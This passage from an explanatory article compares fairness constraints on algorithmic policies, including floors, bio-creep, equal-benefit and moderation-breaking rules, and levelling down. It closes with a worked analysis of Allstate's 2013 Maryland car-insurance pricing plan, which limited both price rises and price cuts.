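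The floor applies to upload success, while the reward metric is picture quality. Suppose the old policy sent both users' videos at 720p. The new one could send the worse-off user's at 360p, which makes them more likely to arrive, and the better-off user's at 1080p if that reduces reliability only a little. Both users would meet the floor, but one would get a picture three times as tall as the other's. Facebook's reward favoured sharper videos only slightly. Even with the largest bonuses, the algorithm would choose 360p over 720p whenever 360p was over 9% more likely to succeed.

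Daulton and colleagues note that their method can handle several constraints on different metrics, so a company could add a floor for quality. But the available quality levels are far apart. The smallest step down, from 480p to 360p, reduces the height of the picture by 25%. If the floor allowed only a smaller drop than that, it would rule out every reduction in quality, including those that prevent failed uploads.

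The permitted loss also depends on whether the company counts successes or failures. If each user's success rate may fall by 5% of its current value, the better-off user can drop from 95% to 90.25%, a loss of 4.75 percentage points, and the worse-off user from 70% to 66.5%, a loss of 3.5 points. The better-off user's failures would then nearly double, from 5% to 9.75%, while the worse-off user's would rise by about 12%, from 30% to 33.5%. If the company instead allowed each user 5% more failures than before, the limits would be 5.25% and 31.5%. This rule is stricter for both users, but it lets the worse-off user lose more than the better-off user (1.5 percentage points compared with 0.25).

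Researchers who study health inequality have the same difficulty. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* explains that for a yes-or-no outcome such as having a disease, relative inequality depends on whether one counts the people who have it or those who do not. When the two users' success rates move to 0.99 and 0.665, the ratio between them rises only from 1.36 to 1.49, but the ratio of their failure rates rises from 6 to 33.5. According to *On the Choice of Health Inequality Measure for the Longitudinal Analysis of Income-Related Health Inequalities*, the choice between counting attainments and counting shortfalls reflects different judgements about equity. The difference between the two users' rates avoids this choice, because it is 0.325 whether one counts successes or failures.

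Ratios and differences can move in opposite directions. *Health inequalities in Germany and in international comparison* describes European countries where, between 1990 and 2010, relative inequality in mortality between education levels rose while the absolute difference fell, because mortality among less educated people fell by a smaller percentage but a larger absolute amount. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) gives an extreme example where two groups' error rates shrink in proportion to 1/n and 1/n², with n the amount of data. At n = 100 the rates would be 1% and 0.01%, so one group has 100 times as many errors as the other, although the difference is less than one percentage point. A limit on ratios therefore does not reliably limit differences, and the difference may be trivial even when the ratio is large.

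### Ten small losses in a row

Facebook measured losses against the policy then in production. If a company does this for every update, each new policy becomes the baseline for the next, and each update can lower a user's rate by another 5%. After ten such losses, the rate would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, of the original. The worse-off user would drop from 0.70 to 0.42. If the better-off user stayed at 0.95, the gap would grow from 0.25 to 0.53, though no update violated the constraint. To limit the total loss over ten updates to 5%, the company would have to set a tolerance of about 0.5% per update.

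Medical researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. A trial may show that drug B is not much worse than drug A, and a later trial that drug C is not much worse than B, but C may still be much worse than A. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the permitted loss partly on the original trials that compared the reference drug with a placebo.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for diagnostic software. They measured the share of ill people the software detects and the share of healthy people it clears. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25 points, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. One approval rule allowed a loss of up to 5 points compared with the last approved version.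 Each update was within this limit, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. By the end, the software was significantly worse on both than the original.

Comparing every update with the first version prevents the software from falling below its starting point, but allows it to lose later improvements. This rule performed worst in a second simulation, in which the proposed updates first improved and then alternately declined and improved. Two stricter rules compared each update with all previously approved versions and kept bio-creep under control in the first simulation. In the second, their caution gave them lower average performance than the rule that kept resetting the baseline, which performed best.

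For video uploads, a similar rule would set the floor at 95% of the best success rate that any earlier policy gave the same kind of user. If the worse-off user once reached 0.80, the floor would rise to 0.76 and stay there. The company would need to estimate what the earlier policies would achieve under current conditions, since networks and phones change.

### The same floor for everyone

Resetting the baseline cannot lower an absolute floor on success rates, and the floor also directly limits the gap between users. If every user's success rate must be at least 0.75, no two users' rates can differ by more than 0.25, since no rate can exceed 1.

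| Rule | Lowest rate for the better-off user | Lowest rate for the worse-off user | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative floor, α = 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.665 | 0.335 |
| Absolute floor of 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Both floors | 0.9025 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The absolute floor alone allows the better-off user to lose about a fifth of the baseline rate. Using both floors prevents this, but no policy can meet the absolute floor if no picture quality gives the worse-off user a 75% chance of success. A relative floor can always be met, since the company can keep the old policy.

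Zhu, Wu and Zheng (2026), in *Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations*, study how to choose a single policy for a whole population when every group must reach the same minimum score. One of their examples has ten policies, three equally large groups and a minimum score of 0.2. The policy with the highest average, 0.700, scores only 0.05 for one group, so it is excluded, and the selected policy averages 0.550.

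That is a large sacrifice, and Zhu and colleagues offer a softer rule that subtracts a penalty for each group's shortfall. The rejected policy falls short by 0.15 in a third of the population, so a penalty of γ per unit lowers its score to 0.700 − 0.05γ. It is still chosen if γ is below 3. A policy-maker using the softer rule must therefore decide how much average benefit to give up to reduce a shortfall, whereas the strict rule sets no limit on that loss.

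The sacrifice can also be small. Zhu and colleagues applied the strict rule to the International Stroke Trial, which compared aspirin, heparin, both drugs and neither in 19,435 patients. A good outcome meant being alive after 14 days without another stroke or major bleeding. Zhu and colleagues required a good-outcome rate of at least five-sixths (83.3%) both for patients under 80 and for older ones.

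| Treatment | Under 80 | 80 or older | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 89.25% | 84.29% | 87.85% |
| Heparin | 87.51% | 79.80% | 85.34% |
| Both | 87.05% | 78.43% | 84.62% |
| Neither | 90.13% | 82.48% | 87.97% |

Giving neither drug has the best average but does not meet the floor for older patients, so the rule selects aspirin. This lowers the average by only 0.12 percentage points and narrows the gap between the age groups from 7.65 points to 4.96. With a relative floor and a baseline of giving neither drug, all four options would pass at α = 0.05, so a policy-maker who maximised the average would continue to give neither drug and the gap would not narrow.

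The result depends heavily on where the policy-maker sets the floor. At 82%, giving neither drug would meet the floor and be the best option. At 85%, all four options would fail because of the older patients. Such small differences are also hard to detect. In simulated trials with 6,000 patients, Zhu and colleagues' method correctly chose aspirin 74% of the time, compared with 63% when patients were divided evenly.

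### Similar treatment for similar people

Another approach is to compare how the policy treats different people. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) distinguishes "action fairness", which concerns the treatments people receive, from "value fairness", which concerns their outcomes. Floors on success concern outcomes, whereas a rule that similar people must get similar treatment concerns actions and may do little to narrow the gap between two people who differ. For example, the rule may permit completely different picture qualities for a user with a fast connection and one with a slow connection. If it ignored connection speed and required the same quality for both, the slow connection would still cause more failures.

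Rules of this kind can slow learning. The rule of Joseph and colleagues, that software may never favour a worse applicant over a better one, allows the best possible policy, since that policy also prefers better applicants. But the software must treat groups equally until it has enough data to tell which applicants are better. With k groups, an ordinary algorithm starts to perform reasonably well after a number of decisions proportional to k, whereas a fair one may need a number proportional to k³. At those rates, going from one group to ten multiplies the decisions needed by 1,000 rather than 10.

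Someone must also decide who counts as similar. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) considers a regulator who recognises unfair treatment but cannot write down a measure of similarity. The software learns the measure from the regulator's objections. For a certain class of measures, the number of violations above any chosen size stays below a fixed limit, however long the software runs. The rule applies only between candidates in the same round, so similar people can receive different treatment at different times. Gillen and colleagues chose this restriction partly so that early decisions, made with little information, would not bind later ones.

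Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, apply a known measure of similarity to all possible contexts. They consider two actions and write p(x) for the probability of choosing the first in context x. Their rule is:

> |p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

A smaller L makes the rule stricter. An ordinary lending policy might approve one applicant and reject another with almost the same finances because they fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. Under this rule, the probability of approval has to change gradually, so the policy decides applications near the cutoff by random draw.

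The lottery lowers the average reward because it sometimes selects the worse action. It applies only within 1/L of the cutoff, where the two actions differ little in expected reward. The average loss is therefore proportional to 1/L² once L is large enough, so doubling L cuts it to about a quarter. In tests on census records, the software predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Its accuracy over 32,768 decisions was 76.76% with L = 4 and 74.31% with the much stricter L = 0.25.

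Learning the best fair policy is harder when the context has many features, because the right lottery depends on how many people lie on each side of the cutoff at every point along it. With up to three features, halving the average loss per decision relative to the best fair policy takes about four times as many decisions. With four features it takes about eight times as many, and with ten features about 512 times. Xue and colleagues prove that, for at least one common measure of distance, no algorithm can improve on these rates in the worst case by more than minor factors. Some cases are easier, and in some of their simulations with four features the software learned at about the theoretical rate for three.

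Combining similar treatment with a relative floor could correct an arbitrary baseline. Suppose an old rule assigns 1080p to connections of at least 5 megabits per second and 360p to slower ones. Two almost identical users have speeds of 5.0 and 4.9, and both would have a success rate of 0.95 at 360p and 0.70 at 1080p. Under the old rule, the first has a rate of 0.70 and the second 0.95. Their floors at α = 0.05 are 0.665 and 0.9025, so the constraint allows the company to keep both users at their current resolutions.

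A rule could also limit the difference between the two users' chances of getting 1080p to 0.02, with the floor applied to the chance of success before the software draws a quality at random. The user with the floor of 0.9025 can then get 1080p at most 19% of the time, because 0.95 − 0.25 × 0.19 = 0.9025. The other user can get it at most 21% of the time, which gives a success rate of at least 0.8975. The better-served user's floor now protects both users, and their success rates can differ by at most 0.005, but the user who always had 1080p gets it much less often.

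## School funding and infant care in simulation: keeping a gap or reducing it

Guaranteeing each person a minimum outcome does not determine whether the gap between two groups grows, shrinks or stays the same. In *Pragmatic Fairness*, Gultchin, Guo and colleagues (2023) propose two constraints on the gap itself. The *equal-benefit constraint* requires a new policy to bring both groups the same gains, which keeps the old gap. The *moderation-breaking constraint* removes the part of the gap that the choice of action can influence.

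### How the two constraints work

Let Y_old be the outcome under the baseline policy and Y_new the outcome under the new one. For any two groups s and s′, equal benefit requires:

> distribution of (Y_new − Y_old) in group s = distribution of (Y_new − Y_old) in group s′

If a tenth of one group gains 20 points, a tenth of the other must too. Both groups then have the same average gain, so the gap between their averages cannot change. The constraint allows losses, as long as both groups lose alike.

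As with harm from a drug, nobody can observe these gains directly. Gultchin and colleagues assume that outcomes follow a bell curve and calculate the largest and smallest possible share of each group whose gain is below a given level. They then make these bounds match across groups, though the true distributions of gains could still differ.

Moderation breaking starts by splitting the expected outcome into three parts:

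> E[Y | a, s, x] = f(s, x) + g(a, s, x) + h(a, x)

No action can change f. The part h is the effect of the action that is the same for both groups, and g is the effect that depends on the group. Statisticians call this dependence moderation. The constraint limits the difference in g, averaged over each group under the new policy:

> (average of g in group s − average of g in group s′)² ≤ ε

Here ε is the slack the policy-maker allows.

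Suppose half of a city's schools are majority-white. Without extra funding, 50% of students in those schools take a college entrance exam, compared with 40% in the others. Each unit of funding raises the rate by 10 percentage points in majority-white schools and by 5 in the others. Every school now gets two units. The new policy may give each school between one and four units, as long as the average is at most 3.5.

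| Policy | Units for majority-white schools | Units for other schools | Exam rate in majority-white schools | Exam rate in other schools | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 2 | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| Highest average | 4 | 3 | 90% | 55% | 35 |
| Equal benefit | 3 | 4 | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| Moderation breaking, as strict as possible | 1 | 4 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

In this example, g is 5 points per unit in majority-white schools and zero elsewhere. The strictest version of moderation breaking therefore gives majority-white schools as little as it can.

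But the split is not unique. The effect of funding could equally be described as 10 points per unit in every school, minus 5 per unit in the other schools. Then g is zero in majority-white schools, and the constraint limits the other schools to one unit. Majority-white schools can have four, and the gap grows to 45 points (90% compared with 45%). Both descriptions give the same predicted outcomes, so data cannot show which is right. Gultchin and colleagues discuss a related problem, that g could absorb the other two parts, but report that they did not see this happen. A policy-maker using the constraint would still have to decide which group's response to funding counts as normal.

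### What the experiments found

The first experiment uses data on 345 New York City public schools, again divided by whether most students are white. The data include advanced courses and the number of counsellors but no funding decisions, so Gultchin and colleagues generated funding levels with a formula. They then generated exam rates by combining the real rates with simulated effects of funding.

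The second experiment uses data from the Infant Health and Development Program, which provided child care and home visits for premature babies with low birth weight. The action is the number of days in the programme, the outcome is a cognitive test score at age three, and the groups are children of white and of non-white mothers. Families chose how many days to attend, but the researchers treat the number of days as something a policy could assign. For the tests of moderation breaking, they resampled each dataset to 20,000 cases, which adds no information about new schools or families.

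Under a strict moderation-breaking limit, the software assigned less funding or fewer days of care to more of the privileged group and gave the other group the maximum allowed. Loosening the limit raised the average outcome somewhat, and most of the increase went to the privileged group. Simply hiding race from the software changed neither the average outcome nor the disparity that the limit targets.

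In both experiments, moderation breaking gave a better average outcome than the baseline. But it did not hold total spending constant, and its permitted range of actions could be up to three times as wide as the range in the data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from spending more rather than using the same money better.

The researchers tested equal benefit only on the schools, because the infant data did not suit the bell-curve assumption. Tightening this constraint hardly changed either group's average outcome, which suggests that a policy can provide equal benefit without making outcomes much worse. But the funding levels also looked similar with and without the constraint. The method estimates a new policy's results from past cases, giving more weight to those in which the school received funding the policy would be likely to choose. This favours policies that resemble past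 practice, so the constrained and unconstrained policies may have had little room to differ.

The estimated outcome for majority-white schools was also unusually high. These schools make up only 7% of the data, or about 24 schools, and Gultchin and colleagues suspect that their estimation method extrapolated badly. They also chose the simulated noise to fit the bell-curve assumption. The experiments show how the constraints work, but a school district could not use them to estimate how much either constraint would worsen outcomes.

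### When is it right to keep a gap?

Gultchin and colleagues defend keeping a gap in two situations. The first is when the gap reflects a legitimate preference. For example, a government redesigning its income tax might want to keep an existing advantage for working mothers. The second is when the available actions cannot fix the cause of the gap. The maker of a health app may expect an update to benefit younger users more, and may want only to avoid widening the health gap between age groups. The researchers recommend moderation breaking when a gap is illegitimate, such as when a company wants more job applications from under-represented groups. The company cannot change which industries people prefer, but it can choose where and how to recruit.

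In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call a fairness measure *bias-preserving* if software that perfectly reproduces the decisions in its data always satisfies it, and *bias-transforming* if such software can fail it. Suppose a company hired 60% of male applicants and 30% of equally able female applicants. Software that copies these decisions exactly makes no errors for either sex, so it satisfies any rule that error rates must be equal but fails a rule that hiring rates must be equal. Of 20 measures in a 2018 review, 13 are bias-preserving.

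Constraints on policies can also be sorted by whether the baseline policy always satisfies them. It always satisfies equal benefit, because keeping the old policy gives everyone a gain of zero. It also always satisfies a relative floor, though a relative floor allows the gap to shrink and equal benefit does not. The baseline can fail moderation breaking or an absolute floor, so these constraints can force a change. Gultchin and colleagues compare equal benefit to a measure that Wachter and colleagues class as bias-preserving, and moderation breaking to one that Wachter and colleagues class as bias-transforming.

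Wachter and colleagues argue that European Union law aims to reduce inequality as well as prevent new discrimination, so an organisation that preserves a significant gap may have to justify it. They do not reject every bias-preserving measure, and the preference for working mothers could be justified. The app maker's limited power explains why a gap might remain, but not why the constraint should forbid narrowing it. For example, equal benefit would reject an update that helped older users more. A one-sided rule, requiring the worse-off group to gain at least as much as the better-off group, would fit the app maker's aim better.

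Neither defence applies to the grades that an algorithm gave English school-leavers in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. The algorithm matched each school's grades to its past results, so strong students at historically weak schools got lower marks than they deserved. There was no good reason to lower their marks because of earlier students' results, and officials could correct the marks, and did so after a public outcry.

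Part of a gap can also be legitimate. In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) consider a child-abuse hotline that decides which families to investigate. Race should not directly affect the decision, but it may be acceptable for race to be associated with behaviour that predicts abuse. Their method finds the "fair world" closest to the observed one, in which race has no effect through the forbidden routes, and uses it to learn a policy. Gultchin and colleagues instead estimate what the available actions can achieve in the world as it is. This is more realistic, but injustices that those actions cannot change remain in their estimates of what is possible.

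### Equality that helps nobody

In the school example, the exam rate in majority-white schools falls from 70% to 60% under moderation breaking and rises to 80% under equal benefit. The other schools reach 60% under both, so moderation breaking produces more equality only by holding back the better-off schools.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this *levelling down*, which means making a group worse off solely to reduce a gap, without making anyone else better off. Their main example is software that predicts who will get lung cancer but misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it detects 70% of cases among Black patients and 85% among white patients. Labelling more Black patients as high-risk raises their detection rate to 78%, but going further would produce too many false alarms. To make the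 rates equal, the developers would then have to relabel some white patients as low-risk until the software detected 78% of their cases too. More white patients would go without follow-up care, without any benefit to Black patients.

Developers usually look for the most accurate software that satisfies an equality rule. Changing the labels the software is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these labels. Raising one group's rate and lowering the other's therefore often loses less accuracy than raising only the worse-off group's rate until the two match. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, rates rose for the disadvantaged sex and fell for the other. Developers often report only the gap between groups, which doesn't show that one group's rate fell.

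The researchers instead propose an absolute floor, which is a minimum rate for every group. A minimum of 78% would require the improvement for Black patients but give no reason to reduce detection for white patients.

A relative floor also limits levelling down. With α = 0.05, detection for white patients could not drop below 80.75%. But this floor is set relative to the baseline, so it does not protect improvements that a group could have had. In the school example, it would let the rate in majority-white schools drop to 66.5%, although they could reach 80% without taking anything from other schools.

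Whether one group's loss helps anyone else depends on the outcome. If students compete for the same college places, fewer exam-takers in majority-white schools may help students elsewhere, but a missed cancer helps nobody. Gultchin and colleagues similarly say that one might want a medical treatment to save the most lives, but might accept less total wealth for a smaller gap.

### Equal treatment and equal outcomes together

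A policy-maker may want men and women with the same qualifications to have the same chance of a place on a training scheme and the same prospects afterwards. Bian and colleagues prove when a choice between two actions can achieve both. The condition is that, for every set of recorded features, neither group does better than the other under both actions.

Suppose that women are 10 percentage points more likely than comparable men to find work if they get the training, and 5 points less likely if they do not. A lottery that admits everyone with probability p makes their prospects equal if:

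> 10p − 5(1 − p) = 0

The solution is p = 1/3. Except in special cases, only one probability works, so the policy-maker cannot also choose p to maximise employment.

If men do better than women under both actions, a lottery with the same odds for everyone cannot make their outcomes equal, but one with different odds for men and women sometimes can. Suppose training raises men's chance of finding work from 30% to 60% and women's from 20% to 50%. Admitting all the women but only two-thirds of the men gives both groups a 50% chance. Unless places are scarce, this is levelling down, because turning men away does not help the women.

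When no policy can satisfy both kinds of fairness exactly, the method of Bian and colleagues first looks for policies that no alternative beats on both. It then picks the one with the best average outcome. They tested it on records of 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme, where success meant working in a start-up soon afterwards. The unfairness scores in the table are average squared differences between men and women whose other recorded features are the same, so zero means no difference.

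| Aim of the policy | Estimated success rate | Unfairness of admission | Unfairness of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest success rate | 23% | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Equal admission only | 15% | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Equal outcomes only | 16% | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Both kinds of fairness | 22% | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The combined method lowered success by only one percentage point and made admissions much fairer. However, the policy that aimed only at equal admission was fairer in both respects. The combined method allows some slack for estimation error, which probably explains why it selected a less fair policy with a much higher success rate. All these estimates are uncertain because the data include only about 89 women.

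Bian and colleagues also applied the method to a Belgian car insurance dataset, where the policy classifies each driver as low-risk or high-risk. Compared with the policy that maximised the insurer's reward, the combined method reduced unfairness in classification from 0.33 to 0.03 and in customers' outcomes from 1.14 to 0.18. The insurer's reward fell by about 8%, from −9.38 to −10.16. The dataset contained no premiums, so the researchers generated them and adjusted them by gender, which created part of the gap that the method then reduced.

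### Gaps that change over time

A decision about someone can change how well they qualify for the next one. In a loan simulation, Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, require two groups to have equal average gains in creditworthiness over many rounds. They split any difference in gains into the direct effect of loans, their delayed effect through people's later circumstances, and changes that would happen even if the bank never lent. These three parts must add up to zero, so the bank's loans have to compensate for the last part, which the bank cannot influence, a requirement that moderation breaking does not impose.

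A second requirement is that people who would benefit equally from a loan should be equally likely to get one. The two requirements can conflict if one group more often reaches a position where loans help. Adding the second requirement tended to reduce the bank's profit, but in one of three settings it also made the groups' gains more equal.

When groups gain equally over time, the gap they started with remains, just as it does under equal benefit. Lear and Zhang therefore offer a version that counts the initial difference as part of the total to be equalised. In simulations, this version brought the groups' creditworthiness closer together than the comparison methods did.

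Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, instead limit the difference between two groups' average credit scores after the lender's decisions. In the worst case for a single round, the lender can lose almost all its profit as the permitted difference approaches zero, even if the groups' scores are nearly alike at the start.

Over many rounds, the lender can reduce the gap at little cost by lending to people whose scores are likely to improve. Suppose it earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, and the borrower's score rises by one point after repayment and falls by one point after a default. Lending is profitable if the chance of repayment is above 80%, but it raises the expected score if the chance is above 50%. A lender that accepts early losses on people between these levels can profit later, once their scores have risen.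 The gap shrinks because scores have a maximum, so people who start lower can catch up with those already at the top.

The proofs rely on favourable assumptions. In the version where each loan immediately changes the borrower's score, the people chosen for investment must rarely default, and their risk of default must fall by at least two-thirds with each success. In a simulation of a million people over 100 rounds that did not meet the second condition, the investment policy still reduced the gap and earned more than three alternatives, one of which maximised immediate profit. But people whose chance of repayment is below 50% in the example never get a loan, so their scores don't change, and any part of the gap that comes from one group having more such people remains.

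## Allstate's price model: limits on each customer's price change

In 2013 the insurer Allstate asked Maryland to approve a car insurance pricing plan that would keep each customer's new price close to their old one. The plan limited price cuts as well as price rises, whereas a floor on upload success limits only losses. The limit on cuts would have kept thousands of people paying far more than the company's own estimate of their risk justified.

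### How Allstate chose a price

Insurers use a *risk model*, fitted to past claims, to estimate how much each customer is likely to cost them. Allstate considered its new risk model more accurate than its old one. According to The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, the new model showed that nearly all of the company's roughly 93,000 Maryland customers were paying outdated prices. Some were underpaying by hundreds or thousands of dollars every six months, and others were overpaying by similar amounts.

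Allstate did not want to charge everyone the new price (the *risk price*) at once, because customers who get a sudden large bill may leave. It therefore added a last step to the calculation, a personal multiplier that would put each customer's price somewhere between the old price and the risk price. In its January 2014 reply to Maryland's regulators, Allstate described the choice of price only as an "iterative process subject to constraints". Allstate (2016) gave a fuller account in a letter to Colorado's regulators, listing four conditions:

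- Each price lies between the old price and the risk price.
- Each price changes by no more than a set percentage.
- The total that all customers pay stays the same.
- Within these limits, customers keep as many vehicles as possible insured with Allstate.

The first two are instance-level constraints, the third is an aggregate constraint, and the fourth gives the reward metric. Allstate used *retention models* to predict which customers would stay after a given price change. The models' inputs included the age of the youngest driver, the number of vehicles and the customer's current price.

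The second condition has two sides. If r is the largest permitted rise and d the largest permitted cut, then:

> (1 − d) × old price ≤ new price ≤ (1 + r) × old price

In Colorado both limits were 20%. Reporters had to work out the Maryland limits from the prices themselves.

### How the reporters found the limits

Because Maryland's regulators had asked for more detail than Allstate first provided, the filing lists three prices for each of 92,792 policies: the old price, the risk price and the price Allstate proposed to charge. The Markup and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2020) could use these prices to find the software's limits without the software itself, since with this many customers a limit shows up as a percentage that no price change goes beyond.

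The reporters first fitted a simple formula that predicted the proposed price from the old price and the risk price. Among customers with the same risk price, the proposed price was about $94 higher for each extra $100 in the old price. Among customers with the same old price, it was only about $12 higher for each extra $100 in the risk price. The proposed price therefore depended mostly on the old price. The formula fitted well except for a small group of customers with expensive policies whose prices would rise by more than 9.5%. The Markup then sorted the customers into three groups.

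| Proposed change | Customers | Share of customers | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut or no change | 48,700 | 52.5% | −0.5% |
| Small rise | 42,191 | 45.5% | About +5% |
| Large rise | 1,831 | 2.0% | +20% |

To find out what separated the groups, the reporters used a decision tree, a method that sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. They built it from 80% of the policies and tested it on the rest. It put 99.7% of customers in the right group, using at most three questions for each. A customer due a rise would generally get a large one only if the old price was at least $1,883.97 for six months and the risk price was at least $381 higher. However, 200 customers met both conditions but would have paid only about 5% more.

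These results do not prove why Allstate chose these prices. Consumer Reports infers that the company expected people with cheap policies to shop around and people with expensive ones to stay. This inference fits the retention models, which used the current price as an input.

A table that Allstate (2015) sent to Louisiana's regulators shows a similar split. It covers 10,930 customers whose risk price was 20% to 25% above their old price. Prices would have risen by up to 5% for about 77% of them and by 15% to 20% for about 17%, with few in between. The table does not show what each group was already paying, so we cannot tell from it whether expensive policies were the trigger there too.

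### Who would have paid most

Three customers from the Maryland filing show how differently the plan treated people. The last column gives the proposed change as a share of the difference between the old price and the risk price.

| Customer | Old price | Risk price | Proposed price | Share of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 32, expensive policy | $2,617 | $3,185 | $3,140 | 92% |
| Man, 32, cheaper policy | $814 | $992 | $854 | 22% |
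| Woman, 45, overcharged | $1,500 | $693 | $1,497 | 0.4% |

The two men live in the same county and were due almost the same percentage increase, but the first man's price would have risen by $522 and the second man's by $39. Even after that increase, the first man would have paid slightly less than his risk price, while the woman would have kept paying more than twice hers.

Relative to the risk price, the customers who stood to lose most were those Allstate had already found it was overcharging. They were due an average cut of $218.47 but would have received $2.46. The withheld cuts came to more than $10.5 million in the first six months.

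Customers aged 41 to 62 were the most likely to get a large rise, probably because their typical prices were already the highest. The filing does not give the number of drivers on each policy, so some of this pattern may come from parents who insure teenage children. Men were also overrepresented in the large-rise group, as were people in zip codes where more than 75% of residents are not white. The filing does not record customers' race, so the zip code result concerns neighbourhoods rather than individuals. About 71% of customers aged 63 or older were due a cut. They were due a median cut of $163.79 but would have received a median cut of $1.64.

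A limit that depends on a customer's old price carries any pattern in the old prices into the new ones, so Allstate could have produced these results without singling out any of these groups.

### How long a correction takes

Suppose a customer pays $2,000 for six months of cover and the risk price is $1,500. If Allstate cut the price by the largest permitted amount at every renewal, the correction would be complete after the smallest number of renewals, n, for which:

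> 2,000 × (1 − d)ⁿ ≤ 1,500

| Limit on cuts | Renewals needed | Time | Total paid above the risk price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Maryland) | 58 | 29 years | About $13,400 |
| 5% | 6 | 3 years | About $1,100 |
| 20% (Colorado) | 2 | 1 year | $100 |

A customer in the opposite position pays $1,500 when the risk price is $2,000. If the price rises by 5% at each renewal, it reaches the risk price at the sixth, and by then the customer has paid about $1,300 less in total than the risk price would have required. Under the Maryland limits, the extra amount Allstate would collect from the first customer is therefore about ten times what it would give up on the second.

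Some real customers' prices were much further from their risk prices. A 36-year-old man was paying more than $7,500, about twice his risk price. If his price fell by 0.5% at each renewal, it would take about 139 renewals, or nearly 70 years, to reach his risk price. Allstate proposed a first cut of $26, which is less than 0.5%.

All these times assume that the price falls by the full limit at every renewal, which Allstate never promised. It told Colorado that prices do not move automatically at renewal and that "no mechanism" forces them all the way to the risk price. It also thought insurers might soon replace their risk models every one to three years. At that rate, the risk price would change many times over 29 years before the customer reached it.

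Some states made Allstate add a minimum movement towards the risk price. Unlike a limit on change, this kind of rule requires progress. If every renewal had to remove at least a fifth of the remaining overcharge, four renewals would remove more than half of the original overcharge, whatever its size.

### What a limit on cuts protects

The limits on rises and on cuts both require the software to stay close to the baseline at every decision, but a customer loses from a rise and gains from a cut. The limit on rises is a safety constraint of the kind Facebook used, with price as the constraint metric. The limit on cuts preserves the income the company gets from the old overcharge. A rule that only measures distance from the baseline doesn't distinguish rises from cuts, so whoever writes the rule has to decide which direction is harmful and to whom.

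Allstate's best argument for limiting price cuts as well as rises is that its estimates keep changing, so a customer whose price fell by a quarter this year might face a steep rise under the next risk model. But the limit on rises would already soften that increase, and the customer would keep the savings in the meantime.

Allstate also argued that any price between the old price and the risk price was sound, because both came from sound estimates of expected costs. Doubts about a new model are a good reason to move prices only part of the way towards it, but not a reason to move one man's price 92% of the way, another man's 22%, and an overcharged woman's less than 1%.

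Limits on price rises cause a more serious problem when the insurer's total income must stay the same. Suppose an insurer has only the two customers above, one paying $500 too much and the other $500 too little. If no price may rise by more than 5%, the second customer pays an extra $75, and the insurer can cut the first customer's price by only $75, or 3.75%, without losing income. A strict limit on rises can therefore delay price cuts for customers who pay too much, unless the insurer accepts less income for a while.

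This does not explain the Maryland limit. The cuts averaged $2.46 for about 48,700 people, or roughly $120,000 in total. The large rises alone would have brought in at least $327,000, since each was at least 9.5% of a price of at least $1,883.97. Allstate could have used that money to make much larger cuts without reducing its total income.

The company also said that keeping customers benefits everyone, because renewing a policy costs less than finding a new customer. In its example, administrative expenses drop from 6.0% of premiums to 5.8% if the share of policies renewed rises from 90% to 92%. On a $2,000 policy that saves $4, which would not make up for a $500 overcharge.

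The remaining dispute was about treating similar people alike. Allstate told Louisiana that it checks that customers with identical risks pay the same price, but that it had not yet found two such customers. This is unsurprising because the new risk model allows more than 10⁷² combinations of characteristics, and the check has no effect if every customer is unique. Allstate accepted that, of two customers who differ only in where they live, the one less likely to leave might get the larger price increase. J. Robert Hunter of the Consumer Federation of America, a former Texas insurance commissioner, objected to this. In Carrier Management's *CFA's Hunter Reacts in Actuarial Battle* (2016), he argued that multipliers designed to keep customers do not reflect risk and lead to unfair discrimination.

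### Maryland's refusal and the later lawsuits

Maryland rejected the plan in May 2014, and no customer there paid the proposed prices. The regulator Geoffrey Cabin wrote that Allstate was failing to limit price rises equally for people with similar risks. He objected to setting a looser limit for some customers than for others, but did not object to limiting rises in general.

Public records list the filing as withdrawn, but a spokesperson for the regulator said Allstate withdrew it only after receiving the refusal. In 2015, the company told Louisiana that no state had disapproved the method.

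Allstate told the reporters that its pricing follows state laws and that the Maryland plan aimed to limit disruption and offer competitive prices. It called their reporting "inaccurate and misleading" because the plan never took effect, but raised no specific objection to the statistics. In 2020 ten other states allowed Allstate plans that mentioned a retention model. The reporters could not find out whether those plans had the same limits as the Maryland plan.

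Customers in California sued Allstate in 2015 for charging more to people who were unlikely to leave. California limits the factors insurers can use to set prices, so the alleged method there was different. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion* reports that an actuary at the state's insurance department testified that drivers with more than 39 years of experience got smaller discounts than their risk justified. An expert for a consumer group estimated the total overcharge at about $1 billion over a decade. Allstate denied setting prices by customers' willingness to pay.

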